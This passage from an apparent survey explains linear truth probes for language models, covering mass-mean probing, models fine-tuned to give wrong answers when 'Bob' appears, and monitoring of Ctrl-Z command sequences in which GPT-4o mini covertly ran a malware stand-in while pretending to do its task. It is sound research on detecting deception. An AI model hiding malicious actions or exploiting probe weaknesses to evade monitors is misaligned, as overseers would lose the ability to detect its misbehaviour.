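The two methods can give different directions from the same data. Suppose that activations have two entries and that truth moves them along the first axis, by +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The statement's length, which is unrelated to its truth, moves them diagonally, by (2, 2) for a long statement and (−2, −2) for a short one. The averages for true and false statements are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0). Logistic regression with a light penalty gives the direction (1, −1).

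| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference of means finds the direction of truth exactly but gets two of the four statements wrong, because length also moves activations along the first axis. Logistic regression gets all four right by choosing a direction in which length cancels out.

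That makes logistic regression the better classifier for statements like these, but not necessarily for others. In a new dataset, some other feature might move a true statement to (1, 3). The direction (1, −1) would misclassify it with a score of −2, while (2, 0) would classify it correctly with a score of 2. The tilt also matters to anyone who wants to change what the model represents. Since (1, −1) equals twice (1, 0) minus (1, 1), adding it to an activation makes the statement look both truer and shorter.

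In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this kind of example to argue for the difference of means, which they call mass-mean probing. They also describe a corrected version, Σ⁻¹(μ_true − μ_false), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. This version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a classical method. If the example above had a little random noise, the correction would turn the direction towards (1, −1). They applied the correction only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements.

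### Simple statements and their negations

Early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they had learned something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark investigated this with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They wrote sets of simple statements, each set from a fixed template. The sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other sets negated the statements about cities and translations, or joined two statements with "and" or "or".

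The negated sets help separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the statement false. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. A probe that detected only likely text would therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on likely and unlikely nonfactual text, and it performed roughly this way.

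To decide where to read the activations, they asked the model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the answer towards "TRUE". Replacements had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and just before the answer. The probes read the activations at the full stop.

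Probes trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, whichever training method the researchers used. Training on only half of each pair was much less reliable. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means probe trained only on "larger than" was 7% accurate on "smaller than", so it got nearly every label backwards.

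Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes pick up a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For statements about cities, this feature might be how closely the city and country are associated, since Beijing and China are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not". Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels the feature's correlation with truth.

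*Truth is Universal* (2024) later explained this more precisely, using a general truth direction, g, and a second direction, p, that points from false to true in plain statements but from true to false in negated ones. In a simplified version, a true plain statement sits at g + p and a true negated one at g − p. A probe trained only on plain statements learns g + p. If g and p are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.5, the probe gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 and classifies it as false. Training on both kinds of statement averages g + p with g − p, which leaves g. The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain facts get negated ones backwards in early layers but classify them well in the middle layers.

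### Larger models and the wording of the statements

On average, probes transferred better in larger models. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models represent surface features of a text, while larger ones also represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

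The trend has exceptions. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists published figures in which a difference-of-means probe trained on cities and tested on negated cities scored 75% in the 13-billion-parameter model but only 37% in the larger one. Three models from one family are also a small sample for inferring a trend.

Garg also measured how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain, by training ordinary text classifiers on the words and letter sequences in the statements, without any language model. The classifiers were no better than chance on cities but reached 99% on "larger than", where a statement that begins with "ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true because the numbers stop at ninety-nine. High accuracy on that set is therefore no evidence that a probe detects the model's knowledge. The transfer results are much better evidence than accuracy within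 a dataset, because the text classifier scored 49% when trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, while the published probes scored 97% in both of the larger models.

### Changing the activations to test the direction

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the feature that the probe reads. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark altered the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. They asked the model to judge whether statements about Spanish translations were true, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of each false statement. They scaled the direction so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one.

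They measured the effect of the change as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and the change raises the figure for false statements to 0.4. That is 1.2 of the 1.6 points between them, an effect of 0.75. An effect of 1 would mean the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones.

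For probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, difference of means had an effect of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression. In the largest model, the effects were 0.81 and 0.61, respectively. We would expect this gap from the two-dimensional example, since logistic regression may tilt its direction to avoid other features.

But the difference-of-means direction from the merely likely text also had an effect of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, though it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood are almost the same in the Spanish set. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses these directions, but it is weak evidence that they represent truth rather than likelihood. Repeating it on the negated translations would have been a better test.

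*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model that only predicts text would form a truth direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell them apart predicts the following text better. A very small model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones.

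### Models trained to err when "Bob" appears

Nothing in these experiments encouraged the model to give false answers. Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" models that give wrong answers in a known way. They fine-tuned each of eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a mistaken rule if it contained "Bob". Bob's rule for addition accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. His rule for regional capitals accepts a city if it is the largest in the region.

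The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could therefore match the labels by detecting either one. On Bob's prompts the two answers differ, and a useful probe would still identify the correct answer, while a bad one would identify the model's answer instead.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of an AUROC gap that a probe recovers:

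share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. On the hardest quarter of the questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe, trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, reached 0.79 on Bob's hardest quarter, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

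| Probe | From Alice's prompts to Bob's | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on one activation | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on one activation | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| First principal component | 66% | 54% |

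Labels clearly helped, and logistic regression did at least as well as the difference of means in most comparisons. The averages hide large differences between datasets. In the harder test, the share recovered by the best probe was 92% for review sentiment but only 40% for science questions.

The result also depends on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Researchers commonly keep the layer with the best held-out accuracy, but this could select a probe that follows Bob, because both kinds of probe score equally well on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues instead chose the earliest layer whose improvement over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the best layer's AUROC were 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88.

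CCS and the principal-component method rarely reproduced Bob's errors, so their accuracy on Alice's prompts was a good guide to their accuracy on his. Both methods can use unlabelled data, but this did not help them. When the researchers trained them on all the prompts, including Bob's, the share recovered fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for the first principal component.

### How far a planted error resembles a natural one

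Some of Bob's mistakes are realistic. To judge whether one sentence contradicts another, he looks for words such as "no" and "never". This rule comes from a known flaw in a real dataset, where such words often appeared in contradictions. A model trained on carelessly labelled data might learn the same shortcut.

The models acquired their errors in a less natural way. Each model learned both the correct and the mistaken answers in a single round of training on one narrow task, with a name indicating which to give, so representing both was useful. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that the training probably overwrote some of the model's natural workings, and that the model had little else to represent alongside the new knowledge. They think it implausible that an ordinary model represents what a particular celebrity knows while it processes unrelated text.

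They also describe a case that their experiment leaves out, in which a model might always rely on something other than truth that happens to match the truth wherever people can check. There would then be no honest "Alice" prompts to train on, only prompts where the truth and this substitute agree. The 75% figure shows that a model can have a correct representation while giving a false output, but not how often this happens when nobody has trained the model on correct answers to the same questions.

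### Training on many datasets at once

A probe trained on one dataset may learn that dataset's peculiarities. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B using TruthfulQA. It scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely above chance. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave an average of 63% on the same eight datasets.

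They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds of task. Accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of means, compared with 65% from asking the model. On Mistral 7B the difference of means reached 77%, but on Llama 2 13B it reached 73.9%, only about one point above the 72.7% from asking the model.

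The variety of the training data mattered far more than the amount. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added kinds of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. Someone who can label only a limited number of examples should therefore draw them from many kinds of task.

Liu and colleagues read this as support for a single truth boundary that works across tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using newer models and seven datasets. Their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between dissimilar tasks, such as trivia and arithmetic. Performance also dropped substantially when probes were trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh.

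They attribute the failures to the angles between the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found values of at most 0.31 across three tasks and five models. However, probes can differ this much even when the datasets share a truth direction. In the two-dimensional example, logistic regression chose (1, −1) because length moved activations along (1, 1). If a second dataset had a feature that moved them along (1, −1) instead, logistic regression would choose (1, 1). The two probes would be perpendicular, although truth lay along the first axis in both datasets.

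Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks together was only slightly worse than probes trained separately for each task. Similarly, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on every kind of true and false statement in the study worked on all of them. One direction can therefore work for many tasks, but a builder may need labelled examples from each task to find it.

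### How well do truth probes generalise?

The results below use different measures, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The Marks and Tegmark figures are accuracies for difference-of-means probes in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, where chance is 50%.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Number comparisons, both ways | Spanish translations | 97% and 97% |
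| Marks and Tegmark | Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 96% and 99% |
| Marks and Tegmark | Cities | Negated cities | 75% and 37% |
| Marks and Tegmark | "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 7% and 55% |
| Mallen and colleagues | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% of the AUROC gap recovered |
| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54% accuracy, against 82% on TruthfulQA |
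| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | Eight datasets from other tasks | About 70% accuracy, against 79% after training on those eight as well |

Probes are most accurate on short factual statements, when misleading features have been balanced out in training. They are much less accurate on Liu and colleagues' mixed tasks, which are closer to what a user would meet. Part of this drop may be due to gaps in the model's knowledge, which no probe can make up for.

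### What labels add and what they import

With labelled examples, a researcher can train a probe to detect almost any concept that the model represents, including one that is not salient. But the probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples, which may not be the concept the researcher intended.

Some of these differences are accidents of how people build datasets. Marks and Tegmark avoided one by drawing false countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true statements. If they had paired cities with false countries at random, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, because so many large cities are Chinese. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write false answers for many of their datasets, so a probe could score well by recognising GPT-4's style. This might help explain why, on two sets of news summaries, logistic regression reached 90% and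 96% when its training data included those sets, but only 64% and 81% when it did not. Running a text classifier like Garg's before training a probe is an easy way to look for such cues.

Labellers' mistakes matter less if they are random. If a tenth of the labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, a tenth of each group belongs in the other, and the difference of means keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its original length.

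Systematic labelling mistakes change the direction that a probe learns. Suppose that truth and popular belief have perpendicular directions of equal strength, t and b, and that they agree on 90% of a balanced training set. Even with correct labels, the difference of means is proportional to t + 0.8b, so it partly measures popular belief. If the labels come from people who hold the popular beliefs, it is proportional to 0.8t + b. Logistic regression can learn to ignore b from the examples where truth and popular belief differ if the labels are correct, but with the popular labels it learns to ignore t.

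If truth and popular belief agree on every training statement, both methods give them equal weight, and better labelling doesn't help. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that these cannot separate truth from popular belief.

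## Combining consistency and labels in one probe

Using both consistency and labels makes sense because they have different weaknesses. Unsupervised consistency methods can train on hard questions but may find the wrong feature. Labels specify which feature to find, though they are reliable only for easier questions.

A builder can train a probe on consistency and labels together, or train on one and keep the other as a check. The builder can also use an unsupervised method to find candidate probes, then use labels to choose among them or only to fix a probe's sign. Canavan and colleagues tested joint training and a way of choosing among candidates on deliberately difficult datasets, and neither worked reliably.

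### Using labels only to fix the sign

CCS does not determine which of its two groups is true, so a builder can run the probe on a few labelled statements and pick the sign that matches most of the labels. If the probe separates true statements from false ones with 80% accuracy, five randomly chosen labels will give the wrong sign about 6% of the time, and fifteen about 0.4% of the time. Weaker probes need more labels, since at 60% accuracy five labels give the wrong sign about 32% of the time.

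Using so few labels carries almost no risk of overfitting, but it can't fix a probe that has found the wrong feature. When CCS sorted film reviews by whether they contained the word "Banana", labels could only have determined whether "Banana" meant positive or negative. The probe would have matched only about half of the labels under either sign, which would at least have been a warning.

The right sign can also differ between the labelled statements and the ones the probe will be used on. Marks and Tegmark's probe for "larger than" statements got nearly every "smaller than" statement backwards in one model. Using labels on "larger than" statements to choose the sign would have given the wrong sign for "smaller than" statements.

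### Adding the two losses together

A more thorough combination trains the probe on both signals at the same time, by minimising a joint loss:

L = L_CCS(unlabelled hard questions) + λ · L_CE(labelled easy questions)

L_CCS is the CCS loss, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is the logistic regression loss without its penalty on large weights. L_CE is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The parameter λ sets how much the labels count.

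As an invented example, suppose that a probe could read either truth or some spurious feature. Truth has a CCS loss of 0.05 on the hard questions and a label loss of 0.20 on the easy ones. The spurious feature is more salient, so its CCS loss is only 0.03, but its label loss is 0.69. That is the loss of a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, so the spurious feature carries no information about the easy labels. The joint loss is lower for truth when

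0.05 + 0.20λ < 0.03 + 0.69λ

which is the case when λ is greater than 0.02 / 0.49, or about 0.04. The table gives the joint loss for several values of λ, and adds a different spurious feature that fits the easy labels as well as truth does.

| λ | Truth | Spurious feature | Spurious feature that fits the easy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
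| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.720 | 0.230 |

A small weight on the labels is enough to rule out the feature that is unrelated to them. But no value of λ rules out the feature in the last column, whose joint loss is always 0.02 below that of truth. This is a case of aliasing, where two features fit the labels equally well. If the labellers share a misconception that the spurious feature reflects, that feature may fit their labels even better than truth does, and raising λ will then increase its advantage.

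The example also overstates how well the joint loss works, because a real probe can add several features together instead of choosing one. The two parts of the loss apply to different questions, so the probe can satisfy the labels with one feature and the consistency requirement with another. Suppose the first entry of the activation represents truth and the second represents political leaning, which appears only in the hard questions. The table shows the centred activations of the "Yes" versions. The "No" versions have the same activations with the signs reversed.

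| Question | Activation | Score with weights (2, 0) | Score with weights (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, true | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Easy, false | (−2, 0) | −4 | −4 |
| Hard, true, left-wing | (1, 3) | 2 | 8 |
| Hard, true, right-wing | (1, −3) | 2 | −4 |
| Hard, false, left-wing | (−1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Hard, false, right-wing | (−1, −3) | −2 | −8 |

The weights (2, 0) classify every statement correctly. The weights (2, 2) classify the easy statements correctly but sort the hard ones by political leaning. Both have the same label loss, because the second entry is zero in every easy question. On the hard questions, the weights (2, 2) give more confident answers, so their CCS loss is about 0.0002, against 0.014 for the correct weights. Training would therefore favor the probe that reads political leaning. Raising λ could help only indirectly, because the label loss doesn't depend on the second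 weight. It could increase the first weight until truth outweighs leaning, as with the weights (8, 2), which classify all six statements correctly.

Canavan and colleagues compare joint training to semi-supervised learning, an established field in which researchers train a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. They point out that their own two sets differ in difficulty rather than size. This matters because a random sample of a dataset will probably contain any distracting feature found in the rest, so training on labels for that sample discourages the probe from using the feature. Training on labels for only the easy questions doesn't discourage the probe from using a feature that appears only in the hard ones.

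### Letting labels choose among candidates

In a post about the same research, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mention another way to combine the two. An unsupervised method first finds several candidate probes using the hard questions, and the easy labels are then used to select the one that tracks truth. The candidates could be the first few hundred principal components, or probes found by running CCS from many random starting points. Burns's plan for superhuman models, which a later section covers, also relies on listing the truth-like features and then picking one.

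This approach needs far fewer labels than supervised training, because the builder uses them only to choose from a list of candidates, not to set thousands of weights. Suppose there are 256 candidates and all but one are unrelated to truth, so each of those has a 50% chance of matching any given label. The builder can flip a candidate's sign, so one that contradicts every label also counts as a perfect fit. With nine labels, about one unrelated candidate will fit perfectly by luck, on average. With 20 labels, the chance that any of them will falls to about one in 2,000.

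Choosing a single candidate also prevents the probe from adding features together. In the example with political leaning, the candidates would be the first and second entries. The second is useless on the easy questions, so the labels would select the first. But this works only if one candidate is close to truth by itself. Principal components are always perpendicular to each other, but the directions of truth and political leaning may not be. If they aren't, each component could be a mixture of the two.

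A less strict version keeps all the candidates and gives more weight to those that rank the easy statements well. Canavan and colleagues make each candidate's weight proportional to

e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

where the AUROC is measured on the easy labels. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore gets 55 times as much weight as one that guesses. That sounds decisive, but if the other 255 candidates all guess, they still have 82% of the total weight between them. The formula also gives almost no weight to a candidate with an AUROC of 0.1, which would rank the statements just as well as the 0.9 candidate if someone reversed its sign.

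### Training on one signal and checking with the other

Every label a builder uses for training is one fewer for testing. Burns discussed this trade-off in 2022 with a reader of his work on CCS, who thought unsupervised methods were mostly helpful for validation. The reader argued that adding whatever labels are available can only make a method more likely to work, but that if the method needs them to perform well, the builder should probably assume it is overfitting. The reader was unsure whether it would be better to train on consistency and validate with labels, or the other way round.

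The warning about overfitting makes sense for hard questions, where we have no labels to check the probe's answers. A probe that works only after training on labels may rely on a peculiarity of the labelled examples that doesn't extend to those questions. A probe trained without labels cannot have learned such a peculiarity from them, so its accuracy on the labelled examples is better evidence that it will work on the hard questions.

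But a probe can need labels for other reasons. In the "Banana" experiment, the probe needed labels because sentiment was less salient than the added word. Another possible reason came up in the same discussion, where the reader estimated that CCS had closed only about half of the gap between the model's zero-shot answers and a probe trained on labels. The study's averages put it at 40%. This would count against CCS if the labelled probe were simply reading the model's honest answers, but a probe also learns from labels what the task is, such as what makes one ending of a story better than another. A need for labels is therefore a reason to test a probe more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the probe has overfitted.

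Burns agreed that unsupervised methods were mostly helpful for validation, but he did not see how consistency could validate a probe trained on labels. He thought it would add little information to learn that such a probe was consistent in the ways people can check. Proofs by Farquhar and colleagues support his view, since they show that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly while tracking any yes-or-no property. Any probe that is accurate on its labelled contrast pairs will also be roughly consistent on them.

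Inconsistency is more informative because it puts a lower limit on the probe's error rate. Suppose a probe trained on easy labels puts both versions of a hard question on the same side of 0.5, calling both true or both false. Exactly one version is true, so the probe has misclassified one of them. If this happens for 20% of the hard questions, at least 10% of the probe's verdicts on the individual statements are wrong, and the builder can work this out without labeling any of the hard questions. The check gives no upper limit, because a probe that detects political leaning instead of truth may still put the two versions on opposite sides of 0.5 every time.

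Some probes can't fail the check. Canavan and colleagues score each question by subtracting the "No" version's score from the "Yes" version's. Swapping the two versions reverses the sign, so the answers to a question and its opposite are always consistent. Only a check that involves other statements could reveal contradictions in such a probe's answers.

In this exchange, Burns and the reader disagreed about how much the source of the training signal matters. The reader thought the central question was how simply a model represents truth. If the model uses a single direction, training a probe on either labels or consistency should find it fairly easily, but otherwise both methods will work poorly. Burns accepted that many unsupervised methods, such as clustering, need a simple representation. He hoped to go further by specifying enough properties of truth that no other feature would have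 all of them, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with that.

### How Canavan and colleagues compared the methods

Canavan and colleagues imagine someone building a probe with unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a language model trained only to predict text. The builder does not know how many of the hard examples are true, whether each has a right answer, or which distracting features they contain. The researchers themselves had labels for the hard tasks and used them to score the results.

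The easy task was always Marks and Tegmark's set of "larger than" number comparisons. This choice is questionable because Garg showed that the wording alone is nearly enough to predict the labels, and probes trained only on this set did badly even on "smaller than". In preliminary experiments on maths problems, Canavan and colleagues tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets and found similar performance. That makes it less likely that the choice of easy task explains their results, though they did not report repeating the comparison on the other tasks.

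They compared the following methods:

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| CCS, or the first principal component | Unlabelled hard questions |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled easy questions |
| Combined probe | Both, through the joint loss |
| Consensus ensemble | Unlabelled hard questions |
| Label-weighted ensemble | Unlabelled hard questions and easy labels |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own answers to hard questions |

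The ensembles consist of 128 or 256 probes, which are either principal components or random directions, in the hope that one of them will represent truth even if the most salient feature does not. In a consensus ensemble, each probe in turn labels the hard questions. If it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of them, it joins with a weight of 1, and otherwise with a weight of −1. Without the negative weights, probes with opposite signs would cancel out. In a label-weighted ensemble, the weights come from the formula above.

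In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, the researchers add those labeled examples to its prompt, and the model labels new ones. This is repeated several times and uses no probe. The researchers also included simple baselines, such as a single random direction, and two "ceilings" that used correct labels from the hard task.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, but the experiments on questions without a right answer used Llama 3.1 70B, and the ones on malicious commands used both. For all the probes, the researchers chose the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and gave each unsupervised probe whichever sign produced the higher AUROC. Both choices used correct labels that the imagined builder would not have, so the results for these methods are slightly optimistic.

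### Features more salient than truth

The first set of tests used GSM8K, the school maths problems. Each prompt contained a correct and an incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a distraction to one solution, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer. In another, the solution's punctuation was changed, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks. In a third, the solution was written in the past or future tense.

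The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model. A method can lose 10 points by following the professor on only some of the questions. For example, a method with 80% accuracy would drop to 70% if it began to follow the professor on a third of the questions, and to 50% if it did so on all of them.

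The probes may not have been at fault here. In most texts, a professor's answer is good evidence about what is correct, and the model had no information showing that the researchers had chosen this one at random. If the opinion changed what the model represented as true, even a perfect belief probe would have lost accuracy. The test measures whether a method finds the right answer, so it cannot show whether the probe read the wrong feature or the opinion changed the model's belief.

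The researchers also tried cluster normalisation, the method designed to remove distractions such as "Banana", but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or the principal-component method. In theory it should have helped, provided it put the questions where the professor preferred the first solution in their own cluster. Perhaps the algorithm grouped the questions by something else, such as the type of maths problem.

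The next two datasets contained naturally occurring distractions. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for whether each is accurate and whether it is left-wing. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched leaning better.

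The combined probe therefore failed too. It followed political leaning even though its labels had nothing to do with politics and its prompt was a direct question about factual correctness. The invented example with weights (2, 2) suggests how this could happen. Comparisons between numbers have no political leaning, so labels on them could not penalize a probe for following it. Alternatively, an 8-billion-parameter model may lack information about whether many of these statements are accurate, which would leave little for any probe to find. But the principal-component ensembles succeeded, which indicates that the activations contained at least some information about accuracy.

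Civil Comments is a collection of comments from news sites, labeled for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The methods had to classify claims such as "This comment is sexually explicit" as true or false. On claims about explicitness, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. On LIAR, the principal-component ensembles had avoided the distraction and bootstrapped prompting had not, so a builder without labels for the hard task could not have known in advance which of the two to use.

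### Training sets with few or no bad examples

Someone training a probe to detect rare misbehaviour will have mostly examples of good behaviour. In theory, this is a problem for methods that centre the activations. Suppose that truth adds 1 to an activation and falsehood subtracts 1. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "True" version has the value 1 and every "False" version has the value −1. Subtracting each group's average turns all of these values into 0, which removes the information about truth. The same should happen if every claim is incorrect.

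Canavan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by varying the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. When all the solutions were correct, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse than on a balanced set, as the theory predicts. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did about as well as on a balanced set, or better.

The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it. The model may represent some incorrect solutions as more clearly wrong than others. In that case, the activations for incorrect solutions would not all have the value −1, and after centring they would still vary along the direction of truth. Correct solutions may vary less. The result shows that an unbalanced training set isn't always harmful, but a builder without labels doesn't know which kind of imbalance is present.

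A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier study called Ctrl-Z. GPT-4o mini tried to complete a task as instructed in the safe sequences, while in the malicious ones it pretended to do so while downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. There were 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and the test set. The researchers made the training set 50%, 99% or 100% safe and measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

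| Method and training set | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard probe, trained on number comparisons | AUROC 0.67 | AUROC 0.87 |
| Every other method, 99% or 100% safe | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |

The larger model's easy-to-hard probe never used the Ctrl-Z training set, so the imbalance could not affect it. The combined probe used the same easy labels plus the CCS loss on the command sequences, and reached an AUROC of at most 0.75. In this case, adding consistency to the labels lowered the AUROC by at least 0.12.

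A large enough λ would have prevented the drop in performance, because it makes the joint loss almost the same as the label loss. Canavan and colleagues do not state what λ they used, but no single value would have suited both models. In the smaller one, CCS trained on a balanced set reached 0.75 while the easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67, which suggests that a small λ would work better there. Someone with labelled malicious sequences could try several values and keep the best, but could also train on those labels directly. Joint training therefore depends heavily on a weight that the builder has no good way to choose.

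Even the figure of 0.87 needs some caution. The Ctrl-Z study used a security protocol that sometimes replaced suspicious commands with ones from a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. After filtering, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one step from the weaker model, while none of the malicious ones did. A classifier that only recognised the weaker model's commands, and called those sequences safe, would rank a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one 58% of the time and produce a tie otherwise. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.58 + 0.42 / 2 = 0.79, which is better than almost every method in the table, even though the classifier would not be recognising malware.

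The methods performed poorly even when half the training sequences were malicious. The researchers attribute this to other salient features, such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that tracked length would rank them little better than chance.

They also suggest a remedy for imbalance that they did not test. A builder could ask the model directly for rough labels, use them to select a more balanced training set, and train the probe on that set. But the rough labels may track a salient feature other than truth. On LIAR, for example, this procedure might balance left-wing and right-wing statements instead of true and false ones.

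### Questions without a right answer

People will also use probes on questions that the model cannot answer or that have no correct answer. A good probe should give these intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political claims, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be recognised as fundamental. They used GPT-4o mini to make sure that the political claims could not be objectively right or wrong.

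They measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths problems, which they call relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores of the maths solutions, P for those of the political claims, and μ for the average of each. Suppose the maths scores are 1 for correct solutions and −1 for an equal number of incorrect ones, so their variance is 1. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 1, which is ideal. If the political claims also score 1 or −1 in equal numbers, relative confidence is 0.5. If they score 5 or 3, because the probe has learned to separate politics from maths, relative confidence drops to 0.1.

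Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems, but the relative confidence of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method was below 60%. If the maths and political scores have the same average, a value of 60% means the variance of the political scores is two thirds that of the maths scores. The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the two datasets. The label-weighted ensemble of principal components was less accurate on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

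Joint training keeps the confidence term in the CCS loss, which may cause problems because it penalises uncertainty even where uncertainty is appropriate. The supervised ceiling avoided this because the researchers trained it on political claims with a target of 0.5. A builder could add similar examples to the easy set, since people can often recognise that a question has no objective answer even when they could not answer a hard factual one. Canavan and colleagues did not test this with the combined probe, and it might not help with factual questions beyond the model's knowledge.

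It is also debatable whether a belief probe makes an error when it gives a political claim a confident score. The model might represent one side of a political dispute as correct, and a probe that reported this would be accurate. The test assumes that the model ought to be uncertain, but the model may not represent the claims as uncertain.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, such as Internal Coherence Maximization. They also left out weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from the labels of a weaker one, and consistency requirements more complex than those of CCS. Mixing maths and politics examples is unrealistic, and the contrast between them probably led some methods to sort the examples by dataset. None of the experiments involved a model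 that tries to interfere with the probe. Both models they tested come from the same 2024 model family.

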